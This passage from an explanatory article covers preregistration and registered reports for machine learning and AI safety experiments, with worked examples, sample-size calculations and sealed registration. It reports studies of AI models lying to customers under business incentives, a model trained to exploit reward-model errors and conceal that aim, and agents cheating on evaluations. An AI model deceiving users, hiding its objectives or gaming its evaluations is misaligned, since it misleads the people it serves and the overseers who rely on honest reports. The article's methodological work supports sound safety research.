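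Claims about how often a behaviour occurs also depend on what the researchers leave out. If they tried 1,000 scenarios and published only the three in which the model deceived someone, those cases would be real, but readers might not realise that the rate was 0.3%.

Selective reporting can also make a model look safer than it is. If the model deceives users in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no deception. A company that draws ten such samples has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean sample, and could publish only that one. Readers could detect this if the company had to register every sample in advance and report them all.

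A claim that a method removes a behaviour needs even more care, because the researchers choose both how to measure the behaviour and how hard to try to bring it back. Registering these choices in advance prevents them from stopping at the first reassuring result. But even a large registered test can't show that the behaviour will never occur in situations outside the test.

### A registered test of a poor measure

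A study can follow a good plan and still mislead. In the made-up honesty experiment from the discussion of vague plans, for example, the registered grading script could detect false statements but miss answers that mislead the user by leaving out something important.

| Answers out of 500 | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| False statements, which the script counts | 100 | 25 |
| Misleading omissions, which the script misses | 50 | 125 |
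| All misleading answers | 150 | 150 |

The registered measure falls from 20% to 5%, a drop three times the researchers' 5-point threshold. The researchers followed their plan without p-hacking or switching outcomes. But the trained model misleads users just as often as before, so the result doesn't support the claim that training made it more honest.

Replication wouldn't reveal the problem, because anyone who used the same script would get much the same answer. In a simulation by Devezer and colleagues, a measurement error produced false results that were almost perfectly reproducible. In a related example, the true slope of a line was 20, but an analysis that ignored the error gave a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 12.

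The registration helps critics because it shows exactly what the script counted as a lie. In a registered report, reviewers could also object before the experiment and ask the researchers to compare the script with human judgements. The researchers would need to check answers from both models, because the script catches two thirds of the original model's misleading answers, which might seem tolerable, but only a sixth of the trained model's.

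## How far have machine learning and AI safety research adopted it?

Machine learning researchers have tried accepting papers before the results exist, but only at small workshops. Most of the field still works without registered plans. In AI safety, one researcher has proposed a registry, another has publicly collected predictions, and some common practices involve deciding part of a study in advance.

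### Three workshops

The first trial took place in 2019 at a workshop of the International Conference on Computer Vision. *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?* (Henriques, Albanie and colleagues, 2019) invited researchers to submit papers without any experiments. Plans were due by 15 July, and researchers whose plans were accepted could run their experiments between 6 August and 26 October. The organisers thought that reviewers gave too much weight to small gains on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), and that groups kept repeating one another's failures because nobody published them. They called the format preregistration, but it was closer to a registered report because reviewers accepted the plans before the experiments were run. VisionBib's *Journals starting with prer*, part of a bibliography of the field, lists seven papers from the workshop.

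Three of the four organisers took the format to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in December 2020. According to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, reviewers had to judge the authors' arguments and experimental design instead of comparing scores. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) contains 23 finished papers. Two of them dealt with robustness (how well a model performs on altered inputs), which is also a concern in AI safety.

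For the 2021 workshop, authors submitted proposals of up to five pages by 19 September. Reviewers had eight days to read them, and authors learned the decision on 22 October. They had until 7 May 2022 to submit a full paper with results, and the second review was meant to check that they had tried in good faith to carry out the plan. The workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals. Only three became papers in the final proceedings, according to dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021*.

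The other seven teams may have run out of time, lost interest or published elsewhere. If teams with disappointing results were more likely to drop out, some publication bias would have returned even though the reviewers had accepted every plan. But because the proposals are public, outsiders can at least see which teams dropped out.

In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues called the 2020 pilot successful and reported several requests to repeat it. They also invited authors from 2020 to discuss their experience. NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021) describes a short talk that included a summary of positive and negative results from the earlier workshops. Such a tally can't be very precise. If half of the 23 papers from 2020 had positive results, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 70%. There was also no comparison group of ordinary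 papers.

dblp's *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists no proceedings after 2021. The organisers don't seem to have explained publicly why they stopped. The small number of finished papers is one plausible reason, and the way machine learning researchers publish is another.

### Fast conferences and few journals

For a column in the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen checked the submission guidelines of the twenty top-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered registered reports. At the time, more than 250 journals in other fields offered them.

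Gundersen points out that AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, which have one deadline and one round of review, while a registered report needs two rounds, one for the plan and one for the results. A conference could hold several rounds, but some authors would miss the last deadline, and the conference would then have to drop work it had already accepted or publish a plan with no results. Researchers also want to publish a new idea before anyone else does, and an extra review slows them down.

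He doesn't think the field is rigorous enough to do without registered reports. In an earlier survey, he and a colleague found that 81% of research at top AI conferences was experimental, and he cites a study that failed to reproduce many recent results on recommender systems. He concludes that he can't make a case against the format, though he thinks it suits journals better than conferences and is no use for exploratory work.

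The review delay may be easier to fix than the deadlines. The 2021 workshop's reviews took eight days, while stage 1 review at a journal typically takes months. A short review can't be as thorough, but it might catch a missing baseline or a badly chosen measure.

Some researchers are still interested. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) wrote that natural language processing researchers rarely discussed preregistration. They drew up questions for preregistering different kinds of studies and also favoured registered reports. The organisers of a workshop at the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) planned to review short research proposals and score how likely they were to accept each resulting paper, whatever its findings. This is weaker than in-principle acceptance because a high score doesn't commit them to accepting the paper.

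### A template for predictive models

Many machine learning researchers think the held-out test already guards them against fooling themselves. They train a model on one part of the data, use a second part to choose among versions, and keep a third part for a single test at the end. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* that researchers may still adjust the model after a poor test result, so that the next result is no longer a fair estimate of the model's performance. They may also choose the problem itself to suit the results.

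An earlier study of social media posts shows how much a model's apparent success can depend on the choice of problem. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least 10 re-posts can be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of re-posts from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could report only the first, as a success, without misusing the test data.

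Hofman and colleagues therefore split the registration into two phases. Their worked example is a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*.

| When | What the researcher records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Outcome and predictors | Survival, from all 11 available features |
| Before training | Test data | A random 20% of passengers |
| Before training | Baseline for comparison | Logistic regression with the same features |
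| After training, before the test | Final method | A random forest of 100 trees, with its random seed |
| After training, before the test | Any earlier use of the test data | None |
| After training, before the test | Changes to the first phase | Dropped sex and age as predictors |

The second phase suits work in which researchers can't know the final model in advance. They can experiment freely during training, as long as they declare any changes before they see the test result.

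The team watched six doctoral students use the template in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible predictors. Several needed reminders to commit to an exact plan, and the team thought some would otherwise have tried two versions of the problem and kept the one that did better. One student registered a plan to fill gaps in the data with the average answer, later decided the most common answer would be better, but kept to the average because of the plan.

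Afterwards the team asked what the students would do if the test result were worse than expected. Three would have kept to the plan. The other three described going back to the test data in ways that could make the final figure misleading unless they fully reported what they had done. Two of those three thought they could keep updating the registration as they went. All of them had just heard an explanation of the template's purpose.

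This study was small and had no control group. With six students, the true share who would reuse the test data could be from about 12% to 88%. Researchers were also available to question vague answers. People who fill in the form alone would probably leave more choices open, as many psychologists did in the plans that Bakker and colleagues scored.

### A registry for safety experiments

Aaron Scher, an AI safety researcher, considered a more ambitious scheme in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. He imagined a journal that would welcome negative results, linked to a registry where researchers could submit a plan and be guaranteed publication. Researchers could then see what others had already tried. He also thought that automated researchers might one day forecast how an AI system will behave by combining thousands of small studies that no person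 would have time to read.

Scher came to doubt his idea. One problem was that a badly run project's failure provides almost no evidence about whether its method works. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of working, and a good team would detect a working method 80% of the time but a weak team only 20% of the time. If both have a 5% false-positive rate, a negative result from the good team lowers the chance that the method works to 17%, while one from the weak team lowers it only to 46%. A useful registry would therefore need reviewers to judge competence, and Scher thought the people best able to do this might have better uses for their time.

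Some safety research is private, so the registry would miss it. Other research is hazardous to publish, and leaving it out could create obvious gaps that lead newcomers to it. Scher wasn't fully persuaded by this worry, since it seems to imply that any clear overview of the field would be harmful. But he thought that researchers who had registered a plan shouldn't be forced to publish a dangerous result, and that their silence after registration might itself reveal information. Private registration would avoid part of this problem, but it wouldn't serve Scher's main aim of revealing missing studies.

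Scher also doubted that researchers had enough incentive to contribute. Writing up a negative result takes time, and few will do it for a journal that their colleagues don't respect. The journal would also need many contributors to be useful. He suggested two easier measures: well-known researchers could argue publicly for publishing negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up. Neither would require researchers to specify their hypotheses or analyses in advance, so these measures could reduce publication bias but not p-hacking.

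### Predictions before a release

Alex Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, took a simpler approach by posting a list of questions before publishing his team's results and inviting readers to answer with percentages. The team had studied a small neural network that moves a mouse through a maze to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. The team wanted to know whether the network would move the mouse towards cheese placed elsewhere or still towards the corner, and how its internal workings produced that behaviour.

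Turner's team had already finished the first phase of experiments, so readers' answers couldn't limit how the team analysed them. Its members had recorded their own predictions during the project, partly to guard against hindsight bias. Turner also promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive or confirmed his hunches. That promise is a little like in-principle acceptance, except that it comes from the author instead of a journal.

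Outside forecasts can show how surprising a result is. One question was whether a simple classifier could locate the cheese from the network's internal activity, halfway through the network, with more than 70% accuracy. Two readers put the chance at 60% and 70%. If these figures are a fair guide to what people would expect without the team's theory, a success could multiply the odds of that theory by at most about 1.7. (One of the two had already talked to the team about its results and warned that this might have influenced the answers.)

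The replies also show how hard it is to write a clear question. Some items began "We will conclude that", so they asked readers to predict the researchers' judgement. One reader asked what this meant, and the other wrote "conclude what you want" in place of a number. On another item, a reader gave a 30% chance that a figure would be at least 25% and a 45% chance that it would be at least 50%. These answers contradict each other if taken literally. The reader had probably treated the options as separate bands, but anyone scoring the forecasts later would have to guess.

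### Replications and an uncertain count

Safety researchers have also started to organise replications. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* sets out plans for a team that would rebuild experiments from their published descriptions, check whether the results hold, and then look for anything odd. The team's founder warns that a team with a mandate to find papers that don't replicate will find them. Registering a plan for each replication would help protect against this, but the principles don't include it.

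The team would also choose papers partly because they seem unlikely to hold up. That is a sensible use of limited money, but it means the failure rate among those papers will overstate the rate in the field as a whole.

Researchers have been setting up a peer-reviewed journal for alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. They plan to focus at first on theoretical and conceptual work, and one editor has said that accepting papers based on their experimental design is probably a low priority.

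Nobody seems to have counted how many AI safety studies have a registered plan. Any researcher can file one on OSF or AsPredicted, so a special registry isn't needed. Trials that measure how much an AI system helps people with a task are probably the most likely to have one, because they resemble medical trials and psychology experiments, where registration is familiar.

### A blind test with a known answer

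Researchers can also guard against wishful analysis by hiding the answer from the analysts. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one team trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to work out what it was.

The first group invented 52 possible errors in a reward model, an AI system that scores another model's answers during training. One was giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. The researchers taught a version of Claude about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. It also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models. They then trained it not to admit having this aim.

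The auditing teams knew only that something might be wrong with the model. They eventually received one example of its odd behaviour and had to explain what caused it and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four teams succeeded. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

The right answer existed before the investigation began, so Anthropic could not redefine it to match what the teams found. A team was very unlikely to succeed by guessing, because it had to name the cause and produce the list of 52 errors. Each success is therefore strong evidence that the team's methods worked on this model. But the teams could choose their methods as they went, and the researchers who had trained the model also graded the reports. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that real training data may not contain a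 small set of documents that explains everything.

An unplanned check changed how Anthropic interpreted the best team's result. The team had used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, and found the crucial documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. At first this looked like a way to extract knowledge that the model was hiding, but Anthropic then found that an ordinary text search of the training data with the same query worked equally well. In a later test that started from one of the model's odd recipes, the sparse autoencoder succeeded and text search failed. Hofman and colleagues' template includes an entry for baselines, and a similar entry here might have prompted Anthropic to ask before the game started whether a simpler method would work as well.

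### Thresholds set before testing

Companies that develop the most capable models also make some commitments in advance. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve of these companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In the process that *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes, a company lists ways a model could cause serious harm and designs safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. If a model can do these tasks, the company takes a step such as delaying the model's release until the company has dealt with the risk.

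Such a framework resembles a preregistration in that the company names a danger and a response before it tests the model. If the company later releases a model that crossed the threshold it set, outsiders can point to the earlier document. However, a framework usually covers many models over a long period, so it leaves out much of what a study plan would specify. The company can also revise the framework.

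How much effort testers put in is an especially important choice. In most research a positive result is convenient, but a company testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find nothing, and a weak test makes that more likely. Suppose the threshold is solving half of a set of tasks, and the model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt. It will solve about 10% of the tasks if it gets one attempt at each, and about 65% at least once if it gets ten independent attempts at each. A company that has fixed the threshold but not the number of attempts could therefore find the same model above or below the threshold.

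Barnett and Thiergart list further assumptions behind these tests, including that the company has thought of all the relevant dangers and that a model would fail the real task if it fails the substitute. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, have outside experts review them, and stop development if the justification is inadequate. A dated list of assumptions would make it harder for a company to change its reasoning after seeing a result.

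Outsiders often can't check even the finished tests. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, when companies summarise attempts to elicit dangerous behaviour, they almost never publish the protocol or the reasons for the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and evaluations by two outside organisations, but it redacted key sections of the risk report.

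Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS require authors to list each safety claim and say what evidence others would need to check it. If that evidence is too dangerous to publish, a confidential panel would examine it, and authors who refused this would have to weaken the claim. The pilot would handle at most five papers per conference. Authors would make these disclosures with the finished paper, so the proposal wouldn't reveal whether they had switched outcomes during the study. But a similar panel could also hold dated plans that are too hazardous to publish, which would answer one of Scher's objections.

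## What has to be fixed in advance in an AI safety experiment?

A company can set a danger threshold for its models and still leave most details of the test open, such as the number of attempts. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 of these open choices and questionable practices under seven headings, from picking the model to reporting the results, and proposes a form for registering the choices in advance. The paper covers behavioural experiments, in which researchers give AI agents tasks such as economic games and moral dilemmas to see how they respond. Many tests for deception or sabotage work in much the same way.

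### Cheap runs and many choices

Vaccaro argues that the risk of researchers searching for the result they want depends on how much another run costs and how many defensible ways there are to do the study. Experiments on people leave many choices open, but recruiting and paying participants limits how many versions researchers can try. Traditional machine learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their test data and measures are fixed. Rerunning an experiment on an AI agent takes seconds and costs pennies, and the researcher chooses nearly everything about it. A researcher can therefore try hundreds of versions and report only one.

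In 2023, however, John Horton and colleagues found it hard to see the benefit of preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that high costs used to discourage researchers from trying many versions of an experiment, and that preregistration can do this instead. Publishing the code lets others repeat the final version but doesn't show them the versions that the researcher abandoned. Sceptics could try other versions themselves, but she thinks few reviewers have the time.

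Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment to show how much results can vary. The experiment tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The versions combined nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before a conversation), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. She scored each version on an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The scores ranged from clearly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and present them as evidence that the effect is general.

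Researchers probably have less freedom than the spread suggests, because each version used a single question and most researchers would average over several. Vaccaro offers the exercise only as an illustration and doesn't claim to have settled whether models anchor.

### The open choices

Two papers can report different results for the same model on the same benchmark without giving readers enough detail to work out why. Frustration with this problem led Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) to write *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, which checks what such papers say about their methods. Studies of individual methodological choices suggest that many of them greatly affect results.

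The **model and its exact version** have to be fixed, because versions that share a name like "GPT-4" can behave differently. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 could tell whether a number was prime 84% of the time, and the June version 51%. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things, reports differences of about 50 percentage points between versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro on some topics.

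**System prompt and wording.** *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, which tests a model as a customer-service agent whose employer would gain by denying customers something they are owed. The researchers first check that the model knows what the customer is owed, so that they don't mistake ignorance for lying. With distrustful customers, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% of dialogues when its prompt gave it only a business incentive, and in 88% when the prompt told it to deny the claim. The first figure measures willingness to deceive and the second mostly measures obedience, but a careless writer could report either as the model's deception rate.

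The sampling settings and the number of attempts per prompt have to be fixed in advance because both can affect the result. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that models' decisions to refuse or comply with a request flipped 7.8% of the time at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts, so the paper recommends at least three attempts per prompt.

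**Token and tool budget.** The number of tokens (word fragments) that a model may read and write has to be fixed in advance, because a larger budget can make the model look more dangerous in one test and safer in another. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models got up to 59% further in simulated cyberattacks when it raised their budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. According to *Think Before You Lie* (2026), models also become more honest the longer they reason. The tools that an agent may use also have to be fixed in advance, because an agent can't tamper with a file that it has no way to open.

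**Refusals, malformed outputs and cheating.** *JudgeSense* (2026) describes a set of 1,000 calls in which a model refused 249 times and gave 168 unreadable answers. Counting both as failures gives a failure rate of 41.7%, but only 22.4% of the answers the model attempted were unreadable. How cheating is counted can matter even more. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, METR's usual rule, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A rule for handling such cases can be short. For example, *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, retries temporary failures and counts consistent refusals as wrong answers.

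**Judge and rubric.** Researchers often use a second model, the judge, to grade the answers. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one judge 12 differently worded sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, although the answers were identical. For GPT-4.1, the range was 2.1 points. Zhang had no human ratings to show which wording was most accurate. Researchers should hide from the judge which model wrote each answer, since *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found that judges changed some scores when given this information.

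The comparison condition has to be fixed in advance. In KnownLieBench, the same untrained model was tested twice on the same cases and had deception rates of 51% and 47%. A researcher who chose between these baselines after seeing the results could make a training method look 4 percentage points better.

**Primary measure.** The same researchers recorded how often models lied, how often the lies worked and how often customers caught them. One kind of honesty training made lies less frequent but no less successful. Another cut the success rate of lies by 32 points in dialogues without the business incentive, but had no clear effect on how often the model lied. Unless the primary measure is fixed in advance, either result could be presented as the main finding.

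**Decision rule.** A statistically significant result may still be too small to matter. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for AI research agents, which requires the lower end of the confidence interval to reach the smallest useful improvement.

### Vaccaro's template

The template asks for exact model identifiers, all settings and limits, and the full text of every prompt, including the judge's instructions. Researchers also name the primary measure, the statistical test, the decision rule and the treatment of refused or malformed answers. If they plan to check the result on other models or wordings, they must list all of them in advance and report all of them afterwards. (Registering every reasonable analysis takes this idea further.)

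Researchers must also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether the early results influenced the hypothesis. They confirm that they haven't begun collecting data for the study itself. If the design depends on a pilot, they can register rules such as "if accuracy is above 90%, we will use the harder questions". Vaccaro's position paper reports no test of whether the template reduces false positives.

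### A worked registration

The invented registration below follows up a real result. KnownLieBench used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, to produce many customer-service dialogues, then trained the model on dialogues in which the customer got what they were owed. The model's deception rate on new cases fell from 51% to 40%, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 3 to 18 percentage points. This was the only clear reduction among five attempts at honesty training on that model.

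| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Training Llama 3.1 8B on dialogues in which customers got what they were owed makes it lie to customers less often. |
| Models | We will train 20 copies on those dialogues and 20 on an equal number of dialogues picked at random. We attach the training settings and a digital fingerprint of the original model file. |
| Held-out test | 600 new cases, none of which we used in training or pilots. Each copy gets one dialogue per case. |
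| Prompts and settings | We attach all prompts. The temperature is 0.7, and the agent has at most ten turns and the five tools listed. |
| Judge | A downloadable model with the attached instructions. It will not know which group a dialogue comes from. |
| Primary measure | The share of dialogues in which the agent makes at least one false claim to the customer. |
| Smallest effect of interest | A reduction of 5 percentage points. |
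| Exclusions | Before training, we will ask the original model what each customer is owed, and keep the first 600 cases it gets right. We will exclude nothing after that. |
| Refusals and unreadable outputs | Refusals count as honest, and we will report their number. We will retry unreadable outputs twice. Any that remain count as lies in the honesty-trained group and as honest in the other. |
| Success | The whole 95% confidence interval for the reduction is above 5 points. |
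| Failure | The whole interval is below 5 points. |
| Unresolved | The interval includes 5 points. We will say so and will not add more runs. |
| Further check | We will report how often the agent never mentions what the customer is owed. If this is more than 5 points higher in the honesty-trained group, we will not call the model more honest. |
| Pilot work | We tried four prompts and two judges on 40 other cases. We chose the prompt that produced the fewest unreadable outputs. |

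The comparison group also receives training, because training on these dialogues can have effects regardless of what it rewards. In the original study, some training made lies more successful whether it rewarded honesty or the company's interests.

The researchers run the knowledge check before training because training could change which cases each group passes, and they would then be comparing the groups on different cases. The original model passed roughly 70% of such checks, so they should expect to write about 900 cases to get 600. They include the further check because a model can mislead people by leaving things out, as in the earlier honesty example.

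### How large a sample?

Suppose the comparison group lies in 50% of dialogues and the honesty-trained group in 40%. To have 90% power to show that the reduction is greater than 5 points, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,060 dialogues.

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval and the 1.28 from the 90% power. The next bracket measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance, and the last is the gap between the expected reduction and the threshold. Showing only that the reduction is greater than zero would take about 515 dialogues per group.

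This formula assumes that the dialogues are independent, but here many come from the same trained copy or concern the same case. *AMEL* (2026) estimates that its 8,387 scores, which came from 63 test items, were worth about 870 independent ones. Training results also vary by chance. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), repeating the same training with a different random seed changed a model's harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.82.

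A better calculation includes both kinds of variation. Suppose the copies' true lying rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the effect of training varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 points. With k copies per group and c cases, the standard error (SE) of the reduction, in percentage points, is given by

SE² = 2 × 3²/k + 20²/c + 4,900/(k × c).

The three terms are the variation between copies, between cases and between individual dialogues. With 20 copies per group and 600 cases, they are 0.90, 0.67 and 0.41, so the standard error is about 1.4 points. A power of 90% requires a standard error of 1.54 points or less (5 divided by 3.24). This design uses 24,000 dialogues and has a power of about 94%. With two copies per group, the number of training runs per method in the original study, the standard error would be at least 3 points and the power below 40%, however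 many dialogues the researchers ran.

If the standard error is as planned, an observed reduction of more than about 7.8 points would count as success and one of less than about 2.2 as failure. The result could easily fall between the two and leave the test unresolved. If the true reduction is 8 points, the chance of success is only about 57%, and the original estimate of 11 points may well be too high because it was the largest of five. The standard deviations of 3 and 20 are also guesses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends estimating the required sample size from a pilot and then adding a margin.

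### Does pilot work give away the answer?

AI researchers almost always have to test a prompt to get it working, so they have often seen some results before they register. The *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org* discourages people from registering a study once any of its data exist. For AI experiments, knowing what the researchers saw and how they used it is more useful than knowing whether any data existed.

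Suppose a training method does nothing, but a researcher tries it with 15 prompts and one of them gives a false positive. If the researcher registers that prompt and tests it on new cases with newly trained copies, the chance of another false positive is 5%. Reusing the old cases or copies would carry over some of the luck that made the prompt look good. A pilot therefore does little harm to a confirmatory test that uses new cases and newly trained copies.

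However, fresh cases can't show whether a real effect also occurs with other prompts. Disclosing the 14 discarded prompts would warn readers that it might not, and running several new preregistered wordings would test whether it does.

The reason for choosing a prompt matters as well. A team at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, describes asking an AI assistant for five versions of an experiment, a small pilot, and a report on which versions avoid scores that are nearly all very low or very high. This is a reasonable way to choose because it doesn't favour either answer, whereas asking which version shows the largest effect would. Researchers can make either request in one sentence, and readers have to trust their account of which one they made.

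### What if a hosted model changes?

The worked example uses a downloadable model partly because researchers can keep the exact file. Many of the most capable models are available only through their developers' servers, where some model names refer to a dated snapshot and others are aliases that the developer can point to a newer model at any time. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested an alias for ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that its balance of helpful and harmful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

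Registering a snapshot instead of an alias avoids the most obvious changes, but outsiders can't confirm that the snapshot stays the same. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine developers and found that none published enough information to verify that the model on its servers is the one in its safety report. A developer can also change the safety filters or hidden instructions around a model without changing the model. Better identification is possible, since the hosting company Replicate labels each version with a fingerprint of its contents.

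Researchers can limit the damage by alternating between the two conditions and finishing within a few days, so that a change halfway through affects both conditions about equally. They can also send a fixed set of questions at the start and end to check whether the model has changed. Some answers will differ even if it hasn't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. Researchers should therefore specify in the plan how large a difference counts as a change, and whether they will then restart both conditions. If they save every output, others can check the grading after the model is no longer available, though they can't repeat the experiment.

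### Sealed registration

Developers collect training data from the internet, so if a public plan contains the test prompts, a later model may be trained on them, and perhaps on the correct answers, before anyone tests it. But if researchers leave the prompts out of the plan, they could replace them after seeing the results.

Sealed registration lets researchers fix their prompts in advance without revealing them until later. The researchers put the prompts and the judge's instructions in a file, add a long string of random characters, and run the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a short code. Changing one letter of the file would change the code, and the random characters prevent anyone from confirming a guess at the contents. The researchers publish the code in the registration, along with the hypothesis, the sample size, the decision rule and a date for releasing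 the file. After the release, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the file is the original.

Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives two requirements: the code must reveal nothing about the contents (hiding), and nobody should be able to match it to different contents later (binding). *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a simpler use of the same tool, in which the researchers locked their evaluation plans with SHA-256 codes and recomputed the codes whenever someone changed the project's files.

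Until the release, readers can't judge whether the prompts are any good. The researchers can publish a few similar examples and show the full file to a reviewer who agrees to keep it private. There is also a risk, as with other private plans, that researchers will seal several files and open only one, or none. A registry could discourage this by listing every sealed file under the researchers' names and holding a copy to release on the promised date.

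A developer whose servers run the test can see the prompts even if the file is sealed. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a system that uses encrypted computer memory to hide the prompts from the developer and the model from the testers. Its creators have used it to run a private safety benchmark on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

Once the file is public, the prompts are no longer safe to use on models trained afterwards. Researchers who also want to test later models can write a large pool of prompts at the start, divide it at random into several files and seal each one separately. They can then open one file after each generation of models and keep the rest sealed.

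## Can a study be registered for a model that does not exist yet?

If an AI model is already available, a registered plan can't show that the researcher hadn't already run the experiment on it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the experiment first, then running it on the next suitable model to come out.

The protocol is designed for scientists who use language models to label data. In the paper's example, a researcher claims that a programme makes people eat less. The researcher gives a model food diaries from two days for each participant and asks it to judge on which day the participant ate fewer calories. The researcher then p-hacks by changing the prompt, output format and temperature until one version shows the effect.

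### The protocol

1. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, trying as many prompts and settings as they like.
2. They register the final procedure and analysis, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. They wait for the first eligible model.
4. They run the registered analysis on that model.

The eligibility rule must be clear enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families, setting limits such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and saying what happens if a company launches a new family. The plan should also state what share of unreadable answers will make the researcher abandon a model and move to the next. Without such rules, a researcher who disliked the first result could call the model unsuitable and try another.

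The wait for a new model is short at the current pace of releases. Someone who registered a study on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited about two weeks on average for a model that Thomas and colleagues considered eligible.

Thomas and colleagues registered their own study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. When the wait is this short, the model has probably been trained before the study is registered, so the protocol depends on the researcher having no access to the model before its release. Safety researchers often work for developers or test models early, so they would need to declare any access or use another company's models.

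### A trial with no real effects

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or an AI. Public chatbots didn't exist then, so the true share of AI reviews should be zero. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, with no programme in between, so the second day should have fewer calories about half the time.

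They planned to run both tasks on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings). Some prompts were neutral, and others hinted at the desired answer, for example by suggesting that polished writing might come from an AI. Other configurations included worked examples, gave the model ten items at once or raised the temperature. A few combinations produced too many unreadable answers to use.

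A result counted as a false effect if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI, or chose the second day in at least 53% of diary pairs. To calculate what they call the mitigation rate, let H(m, c) be 1 if model m shows a false effect with configuration c, and 0 if it doesn't. Let m′ be the next model to give usable answers with that configuration. The mitigation rate is

#{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and H(m′, c) = 0} / #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and m′ exists},

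where # means "the number of". In other words, it is the share of false effects that disappear on the next model.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Usable combinations of model and configuration | 197 | 184 |
| False effects | 23 | 44 |
| False effects that disappeared on the next model | 17 | 32 |
| Mitigation rate | 73.9% | 72.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

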